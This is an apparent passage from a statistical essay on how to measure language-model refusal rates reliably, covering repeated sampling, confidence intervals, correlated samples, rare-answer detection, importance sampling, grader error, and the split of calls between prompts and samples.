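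The averages also include many easy prompts. With Llama 3.1 70B as the grader, 68% of prompts had the same label on all 20 runs, so any subset of their responses agrees automatically. Excluding these prompts from the pooled figures leaves agreement of about 77% for one sample, 85% for three and 93% for ten. An evaluator worried about a particular prompt, perhaps because it has already given mixed results, can expect reliability closer to these figures than to 95%.

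The one-sample figures only measure how stable the labels are, because the chance that one randomly drawn response has a prompt's most common label equals the share of responses with that label. This share depends on the grader. At T = 1, it averages 90.3% with Llama 3.1 70B as the grader and 92.6% with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

None of this measures how well three samples estimate p, the prompt's refusal probability. Three samples can produce only four estimates (0%, 33%, 67% and 100%). If all three are refusals, the lower 95% confidence limit for p is 44% with the Wilson interval and 29% with the Clopper-Pearson interval.

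The paper's recommendations also conflict with each other. In the abstract, it advises against a single threshold and suggests one sample under greedy decoding, three at low temperature, more at higher temperatures and ten when pooling. In the discussion and conclusion, it recommends at least three per prompt, which the discussion raises to ten or more for deployment decisions. The temperature-based advice fits the data better, because three samples at T = 1 fall just short of even the 95% target.

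Larsen recommends using all five seeds for agreement above 97% at T = 0.7 or T = 1. The data cannot support that number, because agreement at five seeds is 100% by construction. Testing whether five are enough would require a larger set of responses at one temperature, preferably split in two so that results from one half could be checked against the other.

The analysis is still a useful warning about single-sample tests. Even in this generous comparison, about one label in ten differs from the majority at T = 1, so the true rate of disagreement is unlikely to be much lower for similar models and prompts.

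### Do estimates settle after 20 to 50 samples?

Broadwater, who developed the repeated-sampling method APST, gives a higher number, about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. The longer of the two papers on the method finds diminishing returns beyond that range, and Broadwater's shorter paper states that estimates for most prompts stabilise only after about that many samples.

The table below gives the Wilson interval at these sample sizes for two prompts, one that the model refuses in 50% of runs and one that it refuses in 90%.

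| Samples | Interval when half are refusals | Interval when 90% are refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% to 70% | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 37% to 63% | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 83% to 94% |

Fifty samples are enough to tell a borderline prompt from one that the model nearly always refuses, but not to tell a refusal probability of p = 0.5 from p = 0.6. Each added sample reduces the error by less than the one before, because the error is proportional to 1/√k for k samples, but there is no sharp change between 20 and 50.

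A running estimate of the refusal rate looks stable after 50 samples simply because one more response can move it by at most two percentage points. The line on a graph flattens even if the estimate is ten points away from the true value.

Averaging over prompts flattens the line further. Broadwater's graph of failure rate against depth combines many prompts at each temperature. If it used 90 prompts, as the main experiment did, with 20 samples each, the average would be based on 1,800 responses. Its sampling error would be at most 1.2 percentage points, compared with up to 11 for a single prompt. A stable average is therefore poor evidence that the estimates for individual prompts are stable. The claim about "most prompts" may still be true in a weak sense, because the estimate for a prompt that never fails is stable from the first sample.

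The shorter paper also reports that failure probabilities rise with depth before levelling off, and concludes that shallow tests underestimate risk. Independent sampling should not produce such a rise. If a model fails on a prompt 10% of the time, a single sample will show a failure in 10% of tests, so the estimated failure probability is correct on average at any depth. The share of prompts with at least one failure does rise with depth, for the same reason that the flip rate does. The longer paper's account is more consistent with independent sampling, because it explains that the one-sample values are averages over prompts and are already above zero.

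Broadwater and Larsen also adjust for temperature in opposite directions. Broadwater took fewer samples at higher temperatures, reasoning that failures are more common there and so take less sampling to find. Larsen advises more samples as the temperature rises, because the labels vary more. Broadwater's approach is reasonable for finding occasional failures, and Larsen's is reasonable for identifying the usual label. For estimating p, the formula generally gives a larger sample size at higher temperatures, as Larsen advises, because higher temperatures tend to pull p away from 0 and 1.

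The longer paper suggests sampling until the estimate is precise enough, which is more useful than setting a fixed number of samples. Evaluators should judge precision by the width of a Wilson or exact confidence interval, not by whether the running average has levelled off. For a 95% Wilson interval no more than 20 percentage points wide, an evaluator could stop after 16 refusals in a row but would need about 93 samples if the results were evenly split. Checking after every response and stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough makes its actual coverage slightly lower than the stated 95%, so evaluators should check only at a few planned points, such as 20, 50 and 100 samples.

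### When repeated samples are not independent

The calculations so far assume that each response is an independent draw with the same p. Broadwater notes that shared server conditions could correlate repeated responses, which would make the intervals too narrow.

The most extreme case is a reused seed, which can make every response a copy of the first. Caching can do the same without the evaluator's knowledge if some layer of the software stores whole responses and returns them for repeated prompts. Prefix caching still allows a fresh random draw. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) tested response caching on 128 problems, using a cache that repeated each of three fresh responses three times to give nine samples. The first two calls always agreed, so a method that used them to predict the accuracy of majority voting gave an interval of zero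 width. The measured accuracy with more votes differed from that prediction by up to 0.78 percentage points, which is a small error but outside the interval.

Broadwater checked for duplicates and reports exactly 100 unique samples for every prompt and temperature, but it is unclear whether "unique" refers to the text or to the requests. Getting 100 different texts for every prompt at T = 0 would be surprising, because Llama 3.1 8B gave identical responses in all five greedy runs for 73% of Larsen's prompts. If "unique" refers to the requests, the check could not detect a cache, because separate requests can return the same stored text.

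A better check is to compare the full responses at a temperature above zero. Short refusals can match by chance, but several identical long answers at T = 1 suggest a cache or a fixed seed. Response times may help too, since a stored response usually arrives much faster than a new one.

Timing creates a subtler dependence. Requests sent in one burst give a good estimate of p under the conditions at that moment, but p may be different on another day. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out that repeated sampling relies on the output distribution staying the same over time. If it changes, taking more samples averages over different periods, and the result depends on when the evaluator collected them.

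*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), which tested answers to questions about H5N1 bird flu, sent each prompt 30 times at T = 1 with 60 seconds between runs. This spacing avoids a single burst, but the runs take only about half an hour, so they would not capture differences between morning and evening or between weekdays. In a refusal test, 30 samples would also leave a margin of about 17 percentage points either way at a true refusal rate of 50%.

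### How much correlation costs

Survey statisticians measure the cost of correlated samples with the design effect. Suppose an evaluator takes m samples in each of several sessions, and any two samples from the same session have correlation ρ. The variance of the estimate is then larger than the binomial formula gives by a factor of

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the total number of samples by the design effect gives the number of independent samples that would be equally informative. For five sessions of 20 samples with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 100 samples are as informative as about 34 independent ones.

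| Way of taking 100 samples (ρ = 0.1) | Design effect | Equivalent independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 session of 100 | 10.9 | 9 |
| 5 sessions of 20 | 2.9 | 34 |
| 20 sessions of 5 | 1.4 | 71 |
| 100 sessions of 1 | 1.0 | 100 |

Taking more samples per session soon adds little precision. With five sessions and ρ = 0.1, no number of samples per session can give a more precise estimate than 50 independent samples would, because the five sessions themselves may be unrepresentative.

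A correlation of 0.1 is large, however. At an average p of 0.5, it means the refusal probability varies between sessions with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. The BF16 rounding shifts that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured would move p by only about two points. Even if one such shift applied to a whole session, ρ would be about 0.002, and 100 samples in five sessions would be equivalent to about 97 independent samples. Rounding differences alone are therefore no reason to spread samples across sessions. The larger risks are changes that affect a whole session, such as a model update, a different provider or a hidden addition to the prompt.

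Comparing sessions can also show whether the refusal probability p varies between them. Suppose five sessions of 20 samples each produce 14, 11, 13, 6 and 16 refusals, or 60 in total. If p were the same throughout, the counts would have a variance of about 20 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 4.8. Their variance is 14.5, about three times as large, which gives a design effect of 3.0 and a ρ of about 0.1. Differences this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if p were constant.

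Treating the 100 samples as independent gives a Wilson interval of 50% to 69%. Treating them as equivalent to 33 independent samples widens it to between 43% and 75%. That is probably still too narrow, because five sessions are too few to measure the variation between sessions well. A t-interval calculated from the five session rates alone runs from 36% to 84%.

Bowyer and colleagues found a similar weakness when they simulated questions that came in related groups. Standard corrections for grouping still produced intervals that were too narrow in small data sets. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate was accurate at every size they tried.

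Before relying on any correction, the evaluator should check why one session differs. In the example, the session with six refusals may have run on a different version of the model. If so, the 100 samples measure two refusal probabilities, and the evaluator should report them separately.

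## Finding rare answers to prompts that are almost always refused

A model that refuses a prompt in every test sample may still answer it occasionally. If it answers in one of every 1,000 samples on average, a test with 100 samples will contain only refusals about 90% of the time. Rare answers matter when many people use the model, or when one person can keep sending the same prompt until the model answers.

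### What a run of refusals rules out

If the samples are independent, a model with refusal probability p refuses k times in a row with probability pᵏ. A long run of refusals is therefore unlikely unless p is high. By the usual 95% standard, the lowest p still compatible with the run is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

pᵏ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives k × ln p = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When p is close to 1, ln p is almost the same as −(1 − p), so

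1 − p ≈ 3/k

By the rule of three, if a model gives no answers in k samples, the upper 95% confidence limit on its answer probability, 1 − p, is about 3/k.

| Answer probability to rule out | Rule of three | Exact number of refusals needed, with no answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 29 |
| 5% | 60 | 59 |
| 1% | 300 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 29,956 |

The limit is one-sided, so it is a little tighter than the two-sided exact interval. If all 20 samples are refusals, the upper limit on the answer probability is just under 14%, compared with 17% for the two-sided interval.

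The answer rate can still be 5% after a test has "ruled out" that rate. A prompt that the model answers exactly 5% of the time will produce 59 refusals in a row about once in 20 tests, so almost 50 of 1,000 such prompts would pass. With one answer in 59 samples, the upper limit on the answer rate rises to about 8%. A test that allows for one answer needs 93 samples to rule out 5%.

Plain sampling becomes impractical for very rare outcomes. Angell and colleagues point out that a harmful output with a probability of one in a million would occur on average once a day in a service handling a million such requests daily. Ruling out that probability for a single prompt would take about three million refusals in a row.

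### Prompts that fail only after many samples

More samples reveal more prompts that can fail, even when the overall failure rate stays the same. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested two models on 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts at a temperature of 0.2. They took five samples per prompt and then, in a separate run, 150. They counted a response as a failure if it was harmful or did not adequately refuse a harmful task.

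| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per response, 5 samples | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate per response, 150 samples | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 5 samples | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 150 samples | 1,554 | 290 |

Of the prompts with no failures in the first run, 16.0% for Qwen and 3.8% for Gemma produced at least one failure in the longer second run. Each prompt had 30 times as many chances to produce a failure in the second run, though the models were no more likely to fail on any one response.

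Even 150 clean responses do not prove that a prompt is safe. Eight of the 84 Gemma prompts that failed in the first run had no failures in the second. By the rule of three, 150 clean responses only put the failure probability below about 2%, so these prompts could still fail occasionally.

The other possible explanation is grader error. A person checked 200 responses and found that about 19% of those the automated grader had marked as failures were acceptable. Some of the failures that appeared only in the longer run are therefore probably false alarms, which also have more chances to occur with more samples.

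### Ten thousand samples per request

Angell and colleagues took this approach much further. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak wording, to five open models and generated 10,000 responses to each request at T = 1, plus one greedy response. A language model trained to score the responses rated each one from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

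| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column shows the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples, not the percentage of responses that were harmful. For Llama 3.1 8B, this figure is 74%. If each of those requests had produced exactly one harmful response, only 0.0074% of all the model's responses would have been harmful.

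The ranking of models also depends on the number of samples. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request. A separate test on 100 of the requests, with 100 samples each, fits this pattern: Llama gave a harmful response to 11% of them and Qwen to 17%.

Which of two models looks safer can depend on the number of responses sampled per request. In a hypothetical example, model A gives a harmful response 5% of the time to 10 of 100 requests, and never to the other 90. Model B gives one 0.05% of the time to 80 of the 100.

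| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmful rate | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| Expected requests with a harmful response, 10 samples | 4 | 0.4 |
| Expected requests with a harmful response, 10,000 samples | 10 | 79 |

A user who sends one request is 12.5 times less likely to get a harmful response from Model B, but Model B looks far worse after 10,000 samples. It would be more useful to someone who can automate thousands of attempts. Both rankings are valid, so any claim that one model is safer should include the number of attempts assumed.

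### False alarms in 10,000 responses

A very small grader error rate can have a large effect on this kind of count. Suppose a model always refuses and the grader wrongly marks one refusal in 10,000 as harmful. The chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 responses is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The perfectly safe model would then appear to give a harmful response to 63% of the requests, close to the figure for Qwen2.5-7B.

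Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the grader can make mistakes, but they report no human check of the responses it flagged. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which contains the grader's original validation, reports an average score of 0.035 for responses that people rated completely harmless. With that average, up to 4.7% of harmless responses could have scored 0.75 or more (0.035/0.75). The real share may be much smaller, but the average is not enough to show that it is below 0.01%.

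*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a later comparison of graders, found fairly high error rates. StrongREJECT agreed with human labels on 89.5% of one set of responses, and the best grader on that set still had a false positive rate of 5.8%. The rate on ordinary refusals must be lower. At 5.8%, practically every request would have had a false alarm within 10,000 responses, yet 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B had none. The errors are probably concentrated on ambiguous responses, such as those that discuss a crime in general terms without giving usable help.

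The Olmo result also helps limit how much false alarms could explain. If all of Olmo's flagged requests were false alarms, spread evenly over the responses, the grader's error rate would be about 1 in 50,000. At that rate, at least 68% of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B would still have produced a harmful response. This is only a rough check, because a grader's error rate can differ between models, and Llama may produce more of the ambiguous responses that lead to grading errors.

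Reading the flagged responses would give a better answer with modest effort. One confirmed harmful response shows that a request can produce one, so a reviewer can then move on to the next request. For Llama 3.1 8B, that means confirming one response for each of about 230 requests. Showing that the grader's false alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000 would instead require checking about 30,000 harmless responses by hand and finding no false alarms.

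### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a small probability without waiting for the rare outcome to turn up by chance. The evaluator draws responses from a related distribution in which the outcome is more common, then gives each response a weight that corrects for the change:

estimate = (1/k) × Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of k responses drawn from the related distribution. P(xᵢ) is its probability under the model being tested, Q(xᵢ) is its probability under the related distribution, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the grader marks the response as the rare outcome and 0 otherwise.

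For example, suppose only one possible response is harmful, and it has a probability of 0.0001 under the model and 0.2 under the related distribution. In 500 draws from the related distribution, it appears about 100 times. Each appearance gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the weights add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the correct probability. With 500 ordinary samples from the model, there is a 95% chance of never seeing the response.

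Plain sampling would need about 1.25 million responses to be equally precise in this example. In practice, the reduction in samples is much smaller, because a model can produce many different harmful responses and their weights vary. Suppose a second harmful response has a probability of 0.0001 under the model but only 0.0002 under the related distribution. There is a 90% chance that it won't appear in 500 draws, in which case the estimate will be too low. If it appears once, it adds 0.001 to the estimate, ten times its probability under the model. The related distribution therefore has to make harmful responses more common while keeping them similar to those the model would give.

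Angell and colleagues used less safe versions of each target model as the related distribution. They chose one version for each target using 10% of the requests, then used it for all the requests. They report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to produce matching estimates, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. They also tested two models on questions that might lead them to flatter the user or invent facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

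The evidence is weaker for the rarest outcomes. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples, which would contain one harmful response on average if the probability were 1 in 10,000. A count of one is compatible with a probability anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also left out requests with no harmful responses in the reference run, which on the figures above would be about 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. This biases the reference values upwards. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, runs with at least one harmful response overestimate it by 58% on average.

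Some published estimates are far too small to check. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful response was 5 in a trillion. Reading such a figure as "extremely rare" is safer than treating it as a measurement.

Importance sampling requires the model's token probabilities because every importance weight contains P(x), which depends on the probability of every token in the response. A service that returns only text does not provide these probabilities, and one that returns only those of the top few tokens at each step may omit one that is needed. The version Angell and colleagues built also requires the model's parameters, so for now outside evaluators can use it only on open models.

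*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a rare-event method that needs only prompts and responses. It uses greedy decoding, so it measures how often a randomly generated prompt leads to a behaviour, not how often repeated samples of one prompt do. The method generates random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, and searches near them for prompts that produce even more extreme ones. Multiplying the share kept at each stage gives the probability of the final outcome, so three stages that each keep 10% give a probability of 1 in 1,000. The tests covered excessively long and repetitive responses, not refusals.

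For a closed service, repeatedly sampling the actual prompt remains the practical choice. If all n independent samples are refusals, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit of 3/n on the answer rate.

### Does greedy decoding hide risk?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that safety checks based on greedy decoding "systematically underestimate risk". They consider a prompt whose greedy response is safe, so a greedy test records no risk. But if 1% of sampled responses are harmful, someone who tries 16 times has a 15% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

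That conclusion is correct for such a prompt, and the results from Angell and colleagues support it for whole lists of requests. But the argument assumes that the greedy response is safe, so it does not show that greedy decoding understates the average harmful rate. Greedy decoding can pick the less common outcome and give a harmful response even if most sampled responses would be refusals. The greedy test then records a risk of 100%.

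Suppose a list has 100 prompts. For 95 of them, the greedy response is safe and a sampled response has a 1% chance of being harmful. For the other five, the greedy response is harmful and a sampled response has a 40% chance of being harmful.

| Test | Expected share of prompts with a harmful response |
|---|---|
| One greedy response | 5% |
| One sampled response | 3% |
| At least one of 2 sampled responses | 5% |
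| At least one of 16 sampled responses | 19% |

The greedy test overstates the risk for users who ask once and understates it for those who ask 16 times. Joshi and colleagues' charts treat a single sample (k = 1) as equivalent to greedy decoding, but the two differ. A single random sample gives the right harmful rate on average, while greedy decoding can give a rate that is too high or too low.

Joshi and colleagues also claim that the hidden risk grows as models become more capable. In their table, Llama 3.1 8B has a harmful rate of 6% under greedy decoding and 32% when one harmful answer among eight samples is enough to count. For a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, the figures are 3% and 28%. But they attribute the results to "our simulations" in the caption and mention "simulated values" in another table. It is unclear to what extent the numbers were measured on the named models, so they are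 weak evidence about real systems.

An evaluator who takes k samples per prompt can report, from the same responses, both the share of responses that were harmful and the share of prompts with at least one harmful response in k samples.

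## Dividing a fixed budget between prompts and samples

With 1,000 calls to a model, an evaluator can send 1,000 prompts once each or 100 prompts ten times each. Testing many prompts is the better way to measure how often the model refuses a kind of request, such as requests for help with fraud. The evaluator needs repeated samples to find out how reliably the model refuses each prompt.

### How the division affects the average

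Suppose an evaluator picks n prompts at random from a large collection, takes k independent samples of each, and averages the n observed refusal rates. This average can miss the true one for two reasons. The chosen prompts may be ones that the model refuses unusually often or rarely, and the samples of each prompt may contain more or fewer refusals than its refusal probability p implies. For a randomly chosen prompt with x refusals, the two variances add up:

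Var(x/k) = Var(p) + E(p(1 − p))/k

Var(p) is the between-prompt variance, which measures how much refusal probabilities differ across the collection. E(p(1 − p)) is the within-prompt variance, the variance of a single sample from a given prompt, averaged over all prompts. Averaging over n prompts divides the sum by n:

Var(average) = (1/n) × [ Var(p) + E(p(1 − p))/k ]

Adding prompts reduces both the between-prompt and within-prompt parts of the variance, while adding samples per prompt reduces only the within-prompt part. For a fixed number of calls, one sample per prompt (k = 1) therefore gives the most precise average.

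Suppose the model always refuses 80% of the prompts in a collection, refuses another 10% half the time, and never refuses the remaining 10%. The average refusal rate is 85%, the between-prompt variance is 0.1025, and the within-prompt variance is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The table shows five ways to divide 1,000 calls between prompts and samples.

| Prompts | Samples of each | Standard error of the average | Standard error for one prompt with p = 0.5 |
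|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.1 points | 50 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.5 points | 35 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.3 points | 22 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 points | 16 points |
| 20 | 50 | 7.2 points | 7 points |

Sampling one response to each of 1,000 prompts gives the best estimate of the average refusal rate but almost no information about any one prompt. Sampling ten responses to each of 100 prompts triples the error of that estimate, but it distinguishes the prompts the model always refuses from most of those it refuses half the time.

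When each of 100 prompts is sampled ten times, a simple way to get the standard error is to calculate one refusal rate per prompt, take the standard deviation of the 100 rates, and divide it by √100. This gives 3.2 points. Treating the 1,000 samples as independent would give 1.1 points, which is too low.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the calls for more questions and then, once the questions ran out, for different wordings of the instructions.

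Repeats become more attractive when good prompts are expensive to write and check. If a new prompt costs as much as c samples, the best number of samples per prompt is

k = √( c × E(p(1 − p)) / Var(p) )

With c = 40 and the variances above, k is about 3.

### When the list is the whole object of interest

Sometimes the evaluator cares only about a particular list, for example because a company runs the same 100 prompts after every update. The choice of prompts then adds no error, and the between-prompt variance drops out:

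Var(average) = E(p(1 − p)) / (nk)

For 100 prompts with the same mix of refusal probabilities, ten samples of each give a standard error of 0.5 points instead of 3.2. The smaller figure applies only to those 100 prompts, not to fraud requests in general.

Published confidence intervals sometimes account for variation between reruns but not for the choice of tasks. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, calculated its intervals from reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

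An evaluator with a fixed list should sample every prompt at least once. If the list had 1,000 prompts and the evaluator tested only 100 of them, ten times each, the standard error would still be about 3.1 points, because the other 900 might differ from those 100. The ideal number of samples for each prompt is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model refuses the prompt, so a prompt with p = 0.5 should get about five times as many samples as one with p = 0.99.

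Sampling each prompt once gives a good estimate for a fixed list of prompts, but it doesn't show how accurate the estimate is, because a rerun might produce different labels. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes sampling every task once and a random subset of tasks a second time. The evaluator picks the subset before seeing any results and averages the two results for each repeated task, so that every task counts equally.

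They tried this on recorded results from 16 model configurations, each with five runs of 880 coding tasks. Their plan used 1,100 runs, made up of one run of every task and a second run of 220 tasks. They compared it with 1,100 runs drawn at random from all 4,400. The plan gave narrower 95% intervals in 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%.

The method does not always help. When Cheng and colleagues skipped some tasks so they could repeat the others more, the intervals were about 30% wider than those from random sampling. In a test where an agent made up to two attempts per run, their main method gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 conditions.

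The plan suits refusal tests in which most prompts get the same label every time. With the example's mix of prompts, about 11 of 220 repeated prompts would change label, a rerun disagreement of 5%. The within-prompt variance is half of that, or 0.025.

### How large the two parts are in practice

The relative size of the two variances depends on the model, the prompts and the temperature. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both for many pairs of models answering the same questions. At temperatures from 0.7 to 1, the variance between samples usually exceeded the variance between questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error due to sampling.

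This differs from the example, in which the between-prompt variance is four times the within-prompt variance, because Wang studied the gap between two models' scores. A hard question tends to be hard for both models, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the effect of its difficulty. This cancellation doesn't occur in a single model's average. The distribution Wang fitted to the questions implies that the between-question and within-question variances are equal for a single model.

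Temperature can change whether the choice of questions or random sampling causes more of the noise in a result. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that the choice of questions caused most of the noise at T = 0.2 and random sampling caused most of it at T = 0.8, while the total noise stayed about the same.

All of Wang's data came from tests of correctness, so the results may not carry over to refusals.

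The number of samples needed per prompt also depends on the measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) sampled each of 12 models 100 times on each of ten prompts that asked for uses of a plastic bottle. Differences between samples from the same model and prompt accounted for 10.6% of the variance in originality but 33.7% of the variance in the number of ideas. A refusal rate and a harm score calculated from the same responses may likewise need different numbers of samples.

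An evaluator can measure both variances in a pilot with at least two samples per prompt. The within-prompt variance is half the average rerun disagreement. The between-prompt variance is the variance of the observed refusal rates, minus the within-prompt variance divided by k. The subtraction matters when k is small. Wang found that leaving it out with five samples per question produced errors of about 70% in the between-question variance of the gap between two models, even with 2,000 questions.

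A cruder method is to run the whole list several times and see how much the overall score varies, but this ignores the separate answers to each question. In Wang's example, with 100 questions and five runs, the resulting estimate was about 500 times as variable as one that used those answers.

### When the grader adds more error than sampling

Adding prompts or samples will not correct for a grader that is too strict or too lenient. Messing measured this effect on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Four models responded to 36 prompts, which left 141 responses after three refusals were removed. Three language models then graded each response as safe or unsafe, using several wordings of the grading instructions and repeating each grading.

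| Source of variation | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Some graders are stricter overall | 43.8% |
| Responses differ within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Graders disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| New instructions affect some graders more than others | 12.4% |
| Wording of the instructions, averaged over graders | under 0.5% |
| Repeated gradings | under 0.5% |

The grader's temperature also made a negligible difference. The three sources that involve differences between graders add up to 73%.

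These results don't show that repeated samples of a model are unnecessary, because the responses were fixed and the repeats measured only whether a grader gave the same text different grades. The share for repeats was also low partly because of the experiment's size. Repeats varied considerably for individual responses, but averaging over about 17,000 gradings made their effect on the overall average tiny. With only three graders, the 43.8% could be quite different for another panel.

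The results are better evidence for using several graders. Messing projected that three graders and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and grading everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Averaging does not show which grader is right, so the evaluator still needs some human labels.

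A refusal test can have the same problem. Suppose the overall refusal rates found by different graders have a standard deviation of 3 points. With the example's 1,000 prompts, each sampled once, the standard error is 3.2 points when one randomly chosen grader is used and 2.1 points when three graders' results are averaged. Ignoring the variation between graders would give a standard error of 1.1 points.

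### Taking more samples of the unstable prompts

An evaluator who wants a result for each prompt can use fewer calls by first taking a few samples of every prompt, then taking more samples of the prompts with mixed labels.

For 200 prompts with the mix in the example, five samples of each take 1,000 calls. About 19 of the 20 prompts with p = 0.5 will show mixed labels. Taking another 45 samples of each of those 19 brings the total to about 1,850 calls, compared with 10,000 for 50 samples of every prompt.

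The weakness of this method is that a prompt with p = 0.9 gives the same result in all five initial samples 59% of the time, so more than half of such prompts would never get the extra samples. Starting with ten samples reduces that share to 35%.

Two-stage sampling also biases the estimates if the evaluator pools all the samples. When a prompt with p = 0.9 gives five refusals in its first five samples, its estimate stays at 100%. When it gives unusually few refusals, the 45 extra samples pull the estimate back towards 90%. Because only the low estimates get corrected, the average estimate is 95%.

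The evaluator can avoid this by calculating the list's average from the initial samples only, and each follow-up prompt's refusal probability from its new samples only. It also helps to take extra samples of some randomly chosen unanimous prompts. In the example, about 181 prompts would look unanimous. If the extra samples for 2 of 20 chosen from them include a different result, the same number of extra samples would probably reveal one for roughly 18 of the 181.

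*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) describes a similar bias in comparisons between models. If the evaluator starts with the hardest items, a model tested on fewer items is tested only on hard ones, and its simple average score is too low.

In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate how many prompts have a refusal probability above a threshold. After each response, they choose the prompt for which they expect another sample to reduce the uncertainty of that estimate most. They tested GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench at T = 1. With thresholds of 0.8 or lower, the method used 54% to 84% fewer calls than sampling every prompt in turn.

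It gave no significant advantage with a threshold of 0.95. The model refused most of the prompts almost every time, and each of these needed many samples to show that p was above 0.95 rather than just below it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly finds that adaptive sampling is most useful when a few problems are very difficult and many are easy.

### The bias from stopping at the first flip

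Sampling a prompt until its label changes gives a biased estimate of p. Sampling stops as soon as the other label appears, and that label is usually the less common one, so the less common outcome is overrepresented. For a prompt with p = 0.9, the observed refusal rate when sampling stops averages 79%. For one with p = 0.99, the observed answer rate averages about 4%, four times the true rate.

The simplest remedy is to use the flip only to select the prompt for more sampling. The evaluator then takes a fixed number of new samples, such as 50, and estimates p from those alone.

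When answers are rare, the evaluator can instead keep sampling until the model has answered r times, where r is at least 2. If this takes N samples, (r − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the answer probability. The obvious estimate, r/N, is too high on average, but the bias shrinks as r grows. With r = 10 and a true answer rate of 1%, r/N averages about 1.1%.

The evaluator also needs a limit on the number of samples. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) took at least 16,384 samples per maths problem and continued until there were 10 correct answers or 32,768 samples. A refusal test can use far fewer samples, but a minimum still prevents one early answer from ending the test.

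Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the evaluator fixed the number of samples in advance. Kher and colleagues avoid this assumption with a Bayesian method that combines the counts for each prompt with a prior. The prior is a distribution that describes which values of p are plausible before any sampling. The result does not depend on why the evaluator stopped sampling, but it does depend on the prior, especially after only a few samples.

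### Pooling information across prompts

Other prompts on the list can supply a prior. The beta-binomial model assumes that refusal probabilities across the list follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and a larger a + b means that the probabilities lie closer together. Among k samples, the probability of x refusals is

P(x) = C(k, x) × B(a + x, b + k − x) / B(a, b)

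where B is the beta function, which statistical software can calculate. The evaluator finds the a and b that make the observed counts for all the prompts most likely. This requires at least two samples of some prompts, because single samples reveal the mean but not the spread.

For a prompt with x refusals in k samples, the updated distribution of p is Beta(a + x, b + k − x), with mean

(a + x) / (a + b + k)

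Suppose the fit gives a = 8 and b = 2, so the average refusal probability is 80%. If the model refuses a particular prompt in all five samples, the updated distribution is Beta(13, 2). Its mean is 13/15, or 87%, compared with a raw estimate of 100%, and its central 95% range is 66% to 98%. The other prompts affect this estimate as much as ten extra samples with eight refusals would.

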